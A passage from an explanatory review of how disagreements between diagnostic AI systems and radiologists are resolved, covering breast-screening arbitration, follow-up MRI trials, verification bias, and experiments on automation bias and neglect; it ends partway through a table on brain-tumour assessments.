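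The AI and the radiologists also had different strengths. Lobular cancers grow in thin strands and often show up only as a slight distortion of the surrounding tissue. The AI flagged 13 of the 14 pure lobular cancers, while the average radiologist flagged seven. Of the 12 triple-negative cancers, the AI flagged eight and the average radiologist ten. If larger studies confirm these differences, arbiters could give more weight to the AI when it marks a distortion than when it marks a few specks of calcium. None of its weaker flags for calcium specks alone was cancer, which fits the London arbiters' complaint about a different system.

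These figures count only cancers that a radiologist or the AI flagged and a conference then confirmed. The true sensitivities must be lower, and the gap could be larger for the AI than for the radiologists, because the conferences dismissed most of the flags that only the AI raised.

### Additional readers in Hungary and Scotland

In the Hungarian and Scottish programmes, a human arbiter looked at the AI's flags only after ordinary double reading had ended without a recall. Across its pilot and routine use, the Hungarian programme found 24 extra cancers by recalling 70 extra women.

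In the first phase of the pilot, a single senior radiologist reviewed 396 AI flags and recalled six women, all of whom had cancer. A radiologist whose every recall is correct is probably being too strict, because a few more recalls would likely find another cancer. In the extended pilot, three arbiters reviewed every flag, including those from the first phase, and one of them made the final decision after seeing all three opinions. In routine use, Ng and colleagues had each arbiter decide alone.

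The table compares these programmes with the trials in Stockholm and Germany.

| | AI flags that led to a recall | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 AI flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, extended pilot | 2.1% | 59% | 13 |
| Hungary, routine use | 4.0% | 23% | 9 |
| Grampian | 4.1% | 20% | 8 |
| Stockholm | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Germany | 17.3% | 7% | 12 |

The German conferences recalled about four times the share of women that most of the others did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. If panels elsewhere were dismissing many tumours that a panel more willing to recall would have caught, the German rate of cancers per flag would probably exceed theirs by more. This is some evidence, though not strong, that panels were already finding most of the cancers that further tests could confirm at the time. The programmes used three different AI products with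 different operating points, cancer was more common in some places than in others, and the German rate rests on ten cancers.

The Hungarian results also help answer a question the London study left open: whether arbiters would decide better if they could see the AI's scores. Ng and colleagues calculated the effect of a stricter operating point. Only 731 of the 2,210 flags in the extended pilot and routine use would have remained, but they included 21 of the 24 cancers. The other 1,479 flags had led to 32 recalls and three cancer diagnoses. High-scoring flags were therefore much more likely to be right, and an arbiter who knew the scores could have been more sceptical of the low-scoring ones. Part of the difference may arise because high-scoring tumours are also easier for arbiters to recognise.

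In Grampian, de Vries and colleagues recorded why the arbiters dismissed 1,290 flags. In 54% of cases, the area looked the same as on the woman's previous mammogram. In another 30% it had benign features, and in 7% it was calcium in a blood vessel. The arbiters saw no lesion in only 2.4%, or about 31 women, so they usually saw what the AI had marked and judged it harmless. If they are dismissing tumours, it is probably mainly because the tumours look benign or unchanged, and less often because the arbiters can't see them.

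The arbiters spent no more than 30 seconds on 848 of the 1,345 flags and recalled only seven of those women, three of whom had cancer. They recalled a larger share of the women whose images they studied for longer, but that could be because difficult cases take more time. Only the interval cancers, which the researchers plan to monitor, will show whether any of the quick dismissals were careless.

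### When the AI reopens a closed case

Four of the 11 extra cancers in Grampian were in women whose mammograms had already gone to arbitration in routine screening, where the arbiter had decided against a recall. After the AI flagged the mammograms, they went to arbitration again, and the senior readers recalled the women.

These four were probably not flagged by the AI alone, since arbitration normally follows a human reader's suspicion. Here the AI compensated for arbiters' mistakes. A service that shows the AI's flags only to its first and second readers would get less of this benefit, because it would have no check on the arbiter's later decision.

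The AI's flags may not account for all four cancer detections, because the additional review also differed from ordinary arbitration in other ways. Two or three senior readers took part, with instructions to recall women even for subtle changes. They might have caught some of the four by reviewing every case that arbitration had dismissed, without AI. A fair test would send a random sample of dismissed cases to a second arbitration alongside those the AI had flagged. If the AI's selection were useful, the second arbitration would find cancer much more often among the flagged cases.

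Another option is to give arbiters the AI's opinion the first time. *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits*, an entry in the ISRCTN registry of clinical studies, describes LIBRA, a study in Leeds in which Mia provides a third independent opinion on cases sent to arbitration. This could help women like the four in Grampian, but not those with tumours that neither reader noticed, because their cases never reach an arbiter.

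### Asking the same radiologist to reconsider

In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues studied an AI alert used in Germany that prompts a radiologist who has just called a mammogram normal to reconsider before any panel is involved. The study included about 261,000 women for whom at least one of the two readers had used the AI software.

The alert appeared for 3,959 of these women, or 1.5%. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times (27%) and kept their original verdict in the other 2,882 cases. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 52 cancers per 1,000 alerts, at least four times the rate for AI flags in any programme in the table above.

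The main reason is probably the high threshold. In Grampian, 12.4% of all the women in the study were flagged by Mia but not recalled by routine reading, so most of those flags were for weak suspicions. People may also find it easier to take an alert seriously when it appears in about one in 65 examinations rather than one in eight.

Each alert contradicted one radiologist, but in some cases the other reader had also flagged the woman, so the consensus conference would have discussed her anyway. Some of the 204 cancers would therefore have been found without the alert. Comparing women screened with and without the software avoids this problem. Readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when using it. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, and although Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for differences between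 the groups, they couldn't rule out that this choice affected the result.

Radiologists who review an alert about their own reading might be expected to defend their first verdict, and they did so nearly three times out of four. Yet panels in the other programmes, whose members often had no earlier verdict to defend, dismissed between 83% and 98% of the AI's flags. Because the programmes used different thresholds, it is impossible to tell from these figures which arrangement is better at recognising correct flags. A service could test this by sending a randomly chosen half of its rejected alerts to a colleague of the radiologist who rejected them.

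### What MASAI can and can't say about disagreements

In all of these studies, it is hard to count the cancers that people dismissed. A randomised trial with long follow-up can at least show how many cancers each arrangement missed in total. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with about 106,000 women, half of whom had ordinary double reading. For the others, a score from the AI program Transpara determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

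Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared interval cancers in the two groups. Lund University, where the trial was based, reported 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a 12% reduction. AI-supported screening had also found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial is good evidence that AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading, as it aimed to show, but weak evidence that AI reduced interval cancers. If AI made no difference to the number of interval cancers, chance would still produce a gap of 11 or more about 40% of the time. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh also cautions in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) that the trial covered only one round of screening, so nobody knows whether the benefits will last.

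The fall in interval cancers is small compared with the rise in detection. If double reading in MASAI found cancer about as often as it did in Stockholm, a 29% increase means around 70 extra cancers, while interval cancers fell by 11. Most of the extra tumours would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Many would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. The same is probably true of many tumours that panels dismiss after an AI-only flag, so counting only interval cancers would attribute fewer missed cancers to those dismissals than a count that included next-round cancers.

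The MASAI mammography trial can't show how well people handled disagreements with the AI, because the radiologists could see its marks when they gave their verdicts. A radiologist who flagged a marked area might have noticed it anyway, and when one ignored a mark, the trial did not record what they would have thought without it. The AI also changed how many people read each mammogram. The difference between the trial's two groups combines these effects, so we can't tell from it whether a better way of settling disagreements would improve on MASAI's results.

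### EDITH

Britain has now started a much larger trial. EDITH began recruiting in November 2026 and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 participants at about 30 screening centres. Each centre uses one AI product, which the researchers assign at random, and every clinic day falls at random into one of three arms:

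- **Double reading.** Two human readers judge each mammogram without AI.
- **AI as second reader.** One human reads the mammogram, and the AI then looks for cancers that the reader may have missed.
- **AI triage.** The AI reads the mammogram first. If it rates the likelihood of cancer as low, one human reads the images, and if it rates it as high, two do. The readers know the AI's rating.

Disagreements about recall go to arbitration by a third expert or a panel. In the triage arm, a mammogram with a very high AI score always goes to arbitration, even if the human readers consider it normal. This goes further than the alert in PRAIM, which a single radiologist could reject. At least two people must take part in every final decision, so the AI and one reader can't recall a woman on their own.

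Each centre that joins starts with a short phase outside the main comparison. During this phase, according to EDITH's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), two experts read the mammograms as usual but may also consider the AI's result. This lets them get used to the system before their decisions count, whereas the London arbiters had only 100 practice cases.

The researchers will consider either AI arrangement a meaningful improvement if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading. They also want it to add no more than two recalls per 1,000, a limit the trial in Germany would have exceeded, because adding the AI to two radiologists led to about ten more. But Lehnen and colleagues estimated that one average radiologist with the AI would have recalled only one more woman per 1,000 than two radiologists did, since replacing a reader also removes that reader's false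 alarms. EDITH's second-reader arm therefore has a reasonable chance of meeting the limit, though much will depend on how strict the arbiters are. If they dismiss nearly all of the AI's unsupported flags, recalls will stay low, but the arm may not find enough extra cancers.

The first results will compare detection and recall rates. The trial will then follow the women for interval cancers and for cancers found at their next screening. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, so three full years of follow-up for everyone would take until late 2031. Researchers could then check what happened to each woman whose AI flag an arbiter dismissed. The second-reader arm will be best for this, because the human reads first there and the two verdicts are closer to independent than in the triage arm.

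EDITH could also provide the first large body of evidence on how individual arbiters differ. Its registration lists readers' behaviour and performance among the outcomes, along with their experience and the number of mammograms they read. NHS readers also take the PERFORMS tests, so the researchers could add those scores to the analysis.

Even so, the trial won't be large enough to rank individual arbiters. In the London archive, the AI flagged about 105 future cancers among 45,602 women. At that rate, the 220,000 women in EDITH's second-reader arm would include roughly 500. If each of the 30 centres had five arbiters, each arbiter would see only three or four. The trial would be large enough to compare the top quarter of arbiters, as measured by PERFORMS, with the rest. If the top quarter recalled 40% of the roughly 125 future cancers they saw and the others recalled 25% of theirs, the difference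 would be too large to attribute to chance.

For that comparison to be fair, the centres would have to assign AI-only flags to arbiters at random, so that the best arbiters didn't get the hardest cases. The registration contains no such rule. Adding one would take little work where single arbiters decide, but at centres with panels the researchers would also need each member's verdict from before the discussion.

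## Disagreements settled by further tests and later outcomes

Ranking arbiters helps a hospital find a better judge of the same mammogram. It can instead collect new evidence about the patient, by ordering a different test or waiting to see whether she develops the disease. But hospitals usually collect such evidence only for patients already suspected of being ill.

### Why dismissed flags look like good decisions

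Suppose two arbiters each review 1,000 cases that only the AI flagged, and 30 of the women in each set have cancer. One arbiter is much stricter than the other.

| | Arbiter A | Arbiter B |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 100 | 20 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 8 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 20% | 40% |
| Missed cancers on record after two months | 0 | 0 |
| Cancers actually missed | 10 | 22 |

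B has missed more than twice as many cancers as A, but after two months her record looks better. Her recalls are right twice as often as A's, and none of her 980 dismissals has been shown to be wrong. Statisticians call this verification bias. It arises because the first judgment determines who gets the test that could prove it wrong.

The bias also distorts the AI's record. The hospital will have confirmed 20 of the AI's 1,000 flags if A was the arbiter and only eight if B was, although 30 were correct either way. A hospital that relied on B's figures might conclude that the flags were nearly worthless and tell its arbiters to be even stricter.

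Testing a random sample of the dismissed women is faster than waiting for the missed cancers to appear. If one in five of the women B dismissed had an MRI scan and the scans found four cancers, there would be about 20 among all of them. That estimate would be rough, since another sample could easily have included two or seven, but ordinary records can't provide any estimate.

*Mammography Study Shows Elevated Future Breast Cancer Risk* (Hall, 2025) describes a South Korean study that provides some evidence about untested flags. The study compared radiologists' verdicts on 82,899 women with those of Lunit's program. Over about five years, women flagged only by the program were 2.3 times as likely to develop breast cancer as women flagged by neither. Women flagged only by the radiologist were 15% more likely to develop it than women flagged by neither.

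These figures don't show that the program was more accurate than the radiologists. When a radiologist flags a woman, she normally has further tests straight away, which would find most existing tumours and leave fewer to appear later. The women were also young (43 on average), and most had dense breasts, which make tumours harder to see. But the flags that nobody acted on clearly had some predictive value.

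### Predicting a cancer and seeing one

Eun Young Kim and colleagues, who ran the Korean study, thought the program might have detected tumours that were hidden on the mammogram, or changes that had not yet become cancer. In the second case, the radiologists correctly judged that the women didn't have cancer, but the program had still identified women at higher risk than most.

An AI that detects cancer judges whether a mammogram shows a tumour, while an AI that predicts risk estimates how likely the woman is to have a cancer that isn't visible on the mammogram or to develop one later. A radiologist who sees no tumour doesn't contradict a high risk score, so there may be nothing for an arbiter to settle. Rereading the mammogram won't reveal a hidden or future cancer.

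*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes AISmartDensity, which combines three models. One estimates a woman's underlying risk, another estimates how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and the third detects suspicious signs. A radiologist can't tell from the combined score which model made it high, but an MRI scan is a reasonable next step in each case.

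### ScreenTrustMRI

ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, tested MRI scans for women whom AI rated as high-risk after a normal mammogram. According to Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, AISmartDensity scored 59,810 women with normal results and rated 4,555 of them (7.6%) as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the trial, about a third of those invited. The researchers randomly assigned 663 to an MRI scan and 652 to ordinary screening alone.

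They then followed the women for 27 months and counted failures of early detection, defined as interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm or cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *The Lancet* published the results at the end of November 2026. There were 4.8 failures per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without, as Hall (2026) reported in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*.

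That is about 3 women against 17. Chance would very rarely produce such a gap, but the counts are too small to show that the true difference is fivefold. By a rough calculation, MRI could have prevented between 40% and 95% of the failures.

Hall describes the 4.8 as the rate among women who had the scan, and Gudmundsson as the rate among women who were offered it. The difference can be large, because women who turn up for a scan may differ from those who don't. In DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, interval cancers fell by half among the women invited but by more than 80% among those who had the scan. The difference matters less in Stockholm, where 84% of the women assigned to MRI had it, and the figure means about three failures on either reading.

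The trial seems to have counted most tumours that the extra MRI scan found as detected in time, whatever their size. Three of these cancers had already reached the lymph nodes, and about a quarter measured 17 mm or more. If all of these had counted as failures, the MRI group would have had more than three. The trial's approach is defensible, since the scan came soon after the mammogram, but it means that the fivefold difference in failures isn't a fivefold difference in large tumours.

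The comparison group also shows what happens when nobody acts on a high AI score. Its failure rate was about nine times that of the women the AI had rated low-risk, whose rate was just under 3 per 1,000.

### False alarms and cost

Salim and colleagues had reported the MRI findings two years earlier. Of the 559 women scanned, the radiologists flagged 95 for further investigation. Doctors biopsied 71 of them and found cancer in 36. The other 35 biopsies were benign. Doctors could not locate the suspicious spot again to biopsy it in the remaining 24, so they scheduled repeat scans.

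At that point, 59 flagged women had no cancer diagnosis, or about 1.6 for each cancer found. Ordinary screening in England produces about four false alarms per cancer. But most of the false alarms in Stockholm led to a needle biopsy, while many women recalled after a mammogram need only more imaging.

In *Forskningsrapport* (2026), Fredrik Strand, the trial's senior researcher, reports that the trial found one cancer for every 15 MRI scans, compared with one in 60 when doctors choose women by breast density. Salim and colleagues judged the cost per detected cancer comparable to that of mammography screening. This is plausible because screening finds cancer in about one woman in 110, so an MRI scan could cost around seven times as much as a mammogram and still match its cost per cancer, leaving aside follow-up tests. Gudmundsson says researchers still need to study whether the benefit to women's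 health justifies the cost.

Scanner capacity and patients' willingness to be scanned also limit further testing. DenseBreast-info's *Can Faster Supplemental Screening Reduce Missed Breast Cancers* (2026) lists scanner capacity and long scan times among the obstacles to routine MRI, and notes that only 59% of the women invited in DENSE accepted. With the same acceptance rate, a programme using the Stockholm threshold would need about 450 MRI scans for every 10,000 women with normal mammograms.

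A cheaper option would be to show radiologists the high-scoring mammograms again. Salim and colleagues planned a reader study to test this. If radiologists could recognise most of the 36 cancers on a second look, better arbitration might replace many of the scans. The study would also help answer the same question about the tumours that the London arbiters dismissed.

The trial took place at one hospital, some of the researchers had developed the AI, and regulators have not yet approved the AI for clinical use. The result needs repeating at other hospitals, ideally by a team with no stake in the software.

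### Rejected flags for blood clots in the lung

Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, can kill within days, so outcomes should be known much sooner than in breast screening. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied an AI that a US hospital system introduced at eight sites starting in 2019. The AI reads CT scans of patients with suspected clots. When it detects one, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and marks the suspicious area. Only the AI reported a clot in 1.7% of 53,880 scans, and only the radiologist did in 1.6%.

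Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only about 13% by the second year. They may have learned which flags to trust, or they may simply have stopped arguing. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, of which 85 show real clots and 15 are false alarms. At first, the radiologists reject 30 flags, including all 15 false alarms and 15 real clots, so they make 15 mistakes. Later they reject only 13:

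- If they have learned, all 13 might be false alarms. They then accept two false alarms and miss no clots, which makes two mistakes.
- If they are merely deferring, they might reject seven false alarms and six real clots. They then accept eight false alarms and miss six clots, which makes 14 mistakes.

The rejection rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the correct answers for the rejected scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that fear of liability could also make radiologists more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it is right.

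Their figures for individual radiologists don't settle it either. The most sceptical 5% rejected at least 65% of flags at the start, 30% by the second year and about 50% by the fifth. The researchers interpreted this as possible over-reliance followed by a return to independent judgment. But a typical radiologist in the study read five or six of these scans a month and so received only about seven flags a year. Even if every radiologist had the same 13% chance of rejecting each flag, about one in 20 of those with seven flags would reject three or more by luck. Much of the apparent variation could therefore be noise.

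Second scans within 30 days offer a glimpse of who was right. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Who saw a clot on the first scan | Patients rescanned | Second scan: both see a clot | Neither does | Only the radiologist does | Only the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 26 | 8 (31%) | 17 (65%) | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| Radiologist only | 48 | 7 (15%) | 26 (54%) | 15 (31%) | 0 |

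The second scans cannot reliably show who was right about the first ones. They suggest that the radiologists were right to reject about two thirds of the AI's flags and wrong in about half of the cases where they alone diagnosed a clot. But patients with a diagnosed clot normally receive blood thinners, so a clot present on the first scan may have gone by the second. Patients whose flags the radiologists rejected probably went untreated, and a clot on their second scan could be new.

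Verification bias is a problem here too. Only about one in 20 patients with a rejected flag had a second scan, presumably often because they were still unwell. The second scan was no more authoritative than the first, since it was the same kind of test, read by radiologists with the same AI. In 15 patients, radiologists saw a clot on both scans and the AI flagged neither, so the second scan left the disagreement unresolved.

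### When more evidence doesn't settle the matter

A further test is best for settling a disagreement when it is safe, affordable and more accurate than both the expert and the AI. For a suspicious area on a mammogram, MRI followed by biopsy comes close to meeting these conditions, provided that the AI refers few enough women for it. Whoever reads the MRI scan has evidence that neither the expert nor the AI had.

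If no such test exists, the hospital has to wait, and the answer may come too late to be useful. ScreenTrustMRI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result more than five years later, and hospitals can replace their AI several times in that period.

A biopsy can also mislead even when the pathologist reads it correctly. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes the patient to unnecessary treatment, such as surgery. Because the biopsy confirms cancer, the AI that flagged it is judged right and an arbiter who dismissed it is judged wrong. An AI trained on such results would learn to find more harmless cancers.

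Nobody can tell which patients are overdiagnosed, but comparing groups gives some idea of how many are. Since the trial assigned women at random, the 652 women without MRI in Stockholm should have had about 35 tumours like the 36 that the scans found. Early detection failed for only about 17 women in that group within 27 months. As with the extra cancers in MASAI, the remaining tumours may include some that the next mammogram would have caught in time and some that would never have caused harm.

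On the other hand, Hall reports that interval cancers fell by 19.4 per 1,000, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in failures. Interval cancers usually come to light because they cause symptoms, so most of those that MRI prevented were probably not harmless. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) covers a less encouraging study from elsewhere, in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography but did not reduce the rate of advanced ones. Overdiagnosis would produce this pattern, although advanced cancers are uncommon enough that a study can miss a real fall. Only longer follow-up in Stockholm can show whether the extra scans save lives.

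Disagreements about treatment are even harder to settle. If an AI recommends an operation and a top expert recommends monitoring, the patient can follow only one of them. If she recovers after the operation, nobody will ever know how she would have done without it. A trial could randomly assign such patients to the AI's choice or the expert's and show whose advice works better on average, but doctors would agree to it only if both options were reasonable. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a death rate above 30% for untreated pulmonary embolism and below 10% with treatment, so no hospital could withhold treatment from a random half of the patients its AI flags.

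## Experiments on how clinicians weigh AI advice

When no further test can settle a disagreement in time, the clinician has to decide how much weight to give the AI's opinion. Researchers can rarely tell from hospital records whether clinicians do this well, but they can run experiments in which people read cases with and without the AI's advice, and measure what changes.

### Too little weight on good advice

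Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI's predictions and some with both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system that gives a probability for each possible finding.

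The researchers used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read each X-ray only once, so memory couldn't influence them. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 X-rays under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 X-rays without the AI and then again with it. The last two designs show how each radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray changed.

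Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York supplied the reference standard. A finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%. As with any expert panel, a radiologist who saw something the five missed got no credit for it.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The other 22%, about 50 people, seem to have been top experts on this task. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted each radiologist's score towards the group average to correct for luck, so this estimate is more reliable than a raw ranking. But CheXpert dates from 2019, and fewer radiologists would probably outperform a current system.

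When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their stated probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds)

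If the two sources are independent, Bayes' rule gives each a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is 16 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without. The odds should rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would reach only 38%.

This is automation neglect, and open distrust of the AI doesn't seem to explain it. The radiologists had studied 50 example cases and figures on the AI's accuracy beforehand, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. The panels in ScreenTrustCAD may have shown it too, since they recalled women much less often after an AI's flag than after a colleague's.

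### How good advice can do harm

The radiologists were less accurate with the AI than without it when its prediction was uncertain, and also when they had already been confident that the disease was absent. Giving good advice too little weight shouldn't cause this, since it only loses some of the benefit. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the drop to a second error, in which radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own.

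Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, recognises it as harmless and puts the chance of disease at 5%. The AI puts it at 30% because of the same shadow. She has already taken the shadow into account, so she should probably stay close to 5%. If she treats the AI's estimate as new evidence, she will raise her own.

The researchers compared the radiologists' assessments with what an ideal reasoner would have concluded. In the table, the error is the gap between the stated probability and the right answer (0 or 1). The error averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

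| Effect of treating the AI's opinion as independent | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, but not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

The large gain in the first group almost exactly cancels the smaller losses in the other two. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the advice made no difference, even though it helped with some patients and harmed others.

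### Giving each case to the AI or the radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to divide the work. Their system uses the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. It weighs the cost of errors against the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10 per patient.

If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI decides almost every case. If it costs much more, radiologists take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. They tend to get the cases where the AI is uncertain. Showing them an uncertain prediction would make them less accurate, and showing them a confident one doesn't help if the AI alone does better and they work no faster with it.

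This recommendation depends on how radiologists currently use AI advice. If they combined the advice correctly with their own opinion, the best system would send many more cases to radiologists working with AI. The recommendation is also based on the average radiologist, but 48% of those in the experiment did better with the AI.

By contrast, the best system in the deferral study by Sun and colleagues, which used the same collection of X-rays, often gave radiologists the AI's advice. But that system chose by type of finding across 14 conditions, while Agarwal and colleagues chose by the AI's prediction and concentrated on two broad findings. AI advice may be useful for some findings and harmful for others, so one experiment is not enough to justify banning it from the reading room.

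### Who gained from the advice

In June 2026, Daniel Martin of the University of California, Santa Barbara released *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, which reanalyzed the data for 15 findings instead of two. Martin found that accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it, or about one fewer error for every 200 findings assessed.

Martin also found that more accurate radiologists seemed to gain less, though this pattern could have been due to chance (p = 0.052). It became clearer when Martin compared radiologists who were similarly well calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was about equally close to their accuracy. By this measure, a radiologist who is right 90% of the time is well calibrated if they are 90% sure on average and overconfident if they are 98% sure.

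Radiologists gained an average of 0.52 percentage points from AI. Each standard deviation of extra accuracy was associated with a gain 0.685 points smaller, holding calibration fixed (p = 0.005), and each standard deviation of better calibration with a gain 0.493 points larger, holding accuracy fixed (p = 0.026). A radiologist one standard deviation more accurate than average, but with only average calibration, would therefore gain roughly nothing.

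A top expert might therefore do better without this AI's advice. This is plausible because she makes fewer errors for the AI to correct, and the AI is less often right when they disagree. But these findings are associations, and in a subsample of 140 radiologists they were weaker and could have been due to chance.

In a similar comparison from mammography, the 2026 study of general radiologists and breast specialists, the generalists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before they had AI and 4.99 with it (Hall, 2026, *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*). The specialists' detection rate didn't change significantly. The generalists' gain didn't come entirely from weighing advice well, because breast specialists rechecked suspicious cases that the first radiologist had not recalled.

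### Too much trust in a missing mark

The opposite error occurs when the AI misses a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS readers judge 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's program. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these (about ten) without AI and 39% (five to six) with it.

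The readers' eye movements changed too. On the missed cancers, their gaze settled on 0.44 spots per second with AI and 0.47 without. This small difference fits the idea that they searched less thoroughly when the program had marked nothing of interest.

The test also included 14 healthy women whose mammograms the program had wrongly marked. The readers' specificity on these rose from 21% to 39% with AI. They may have resisted the false alarms, but some could equally have been following the AI, which displayed marks with scores as low as 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it without AI and only two did with it, perhaps because they found a score of 35 reassuring.

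A more mundane explanation is that the readers flagged fewer mammograms the second time, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whatever the AI displayed. This probably doesn't account for the whole drop, but a group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have helped rule it out.

This test was designed so that the program missed 14 of the 40 cancers. It therefore shows how people react to a miss, not how often misses cause harm. A missing mark could also affect the human readers' search in MASAI, but not in Grampian and Stockholm, where they gave their verdicts without seeing the AI's.

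### Both errors in one person

A radiologist can give an AI too little weight overall and still follow it when it is wrong. Suppose she initially disagrees with the AI in 100 cases, and it is right in 70 of them. If she then sides with it in 30 cases but can't tell its good advice from its bad, she would follow it correctly in 21 cases and wrongly in nine (automation bias), and she would wrongly reject it in 49 (automation neglect).

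If training persuades her to side with the AI 60 times, her mistakes will fall from 58 to 46. She will follow bad advice 18 times instead of nine, but she will reject good advice 28 times instead of 49. A hospital that measured only automation bias would wrongly conclude that the training had made her decisions worse.

The same training would be a mistake for a top expert. When she and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, she is right more than half the time, so siding with the AI more often would make her less accurate unless she also learned to recognise when it was right.

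The two errors may also occur at different stages of reading. A mark draws the radiologist's attention to a particular spot, where she can form her own opinion and give the AI's too little weight. If she searches less carefully because there is no mark, she may never see the tumour or realise there was anything to disagree about.

### Does expertise protect against either?

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results by level of experience.

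Two smaller experiments make similar comparisons. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and colleagues. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category.

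| Experiment | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms rated correctly when the advice was right, then when it was wrong | 80%, then 20% | 82%, then 46% |
| Aneurysm study | Scans with false AI alarms rated unremarkable without AI, then with it | 63%, then 23% | 63%, then 63% |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Wrong advice followed when it came before the reader's verdict | 42% | 30% |

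The most experienced readers in the aneurysm study ignored the false alarms completely, although there were only three readers at each level.

False reassurance from AI seems harder to resist than false alarms. The readers who missed cancers in the British study had a median of 14 years' experience. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna noted that the readers judged false alarms well but failed to notice what the AI had missed. Clauser warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice if its performance declined after a software update.

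These experiments grouped readers by experience, not by whether they were more accurate than the AI, so none of them shows whether top experts are better at resisting wrong advice. In the Dratsch experiment, all three experience groups were about equally accurate when the advice was right, so the most experienced readers' advantage was mostly in resisting wrong advice. That skill and top expertise don't necessarily go together.

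### Letting the AI use the radiologist's opinion

If clinicians weigh the AI's advice badly, a computer could do the weighing instead. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues tested this in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) with 11 consultant radiologists from London hospitals. Each looked at 100 patients' MRI scans, taken without contrast dye, and predicted whether any tumour would light up with the dye. The patients had already had scans with dye, so the researchers could check the predictions against images that neither the radiologists nor the AI had seen.

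Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Who makes the final decision | Balanced accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 | 0.658–0.739 |
| Radiologist who sees the AI's prediction | 0.743 | 0.711–0.775 |
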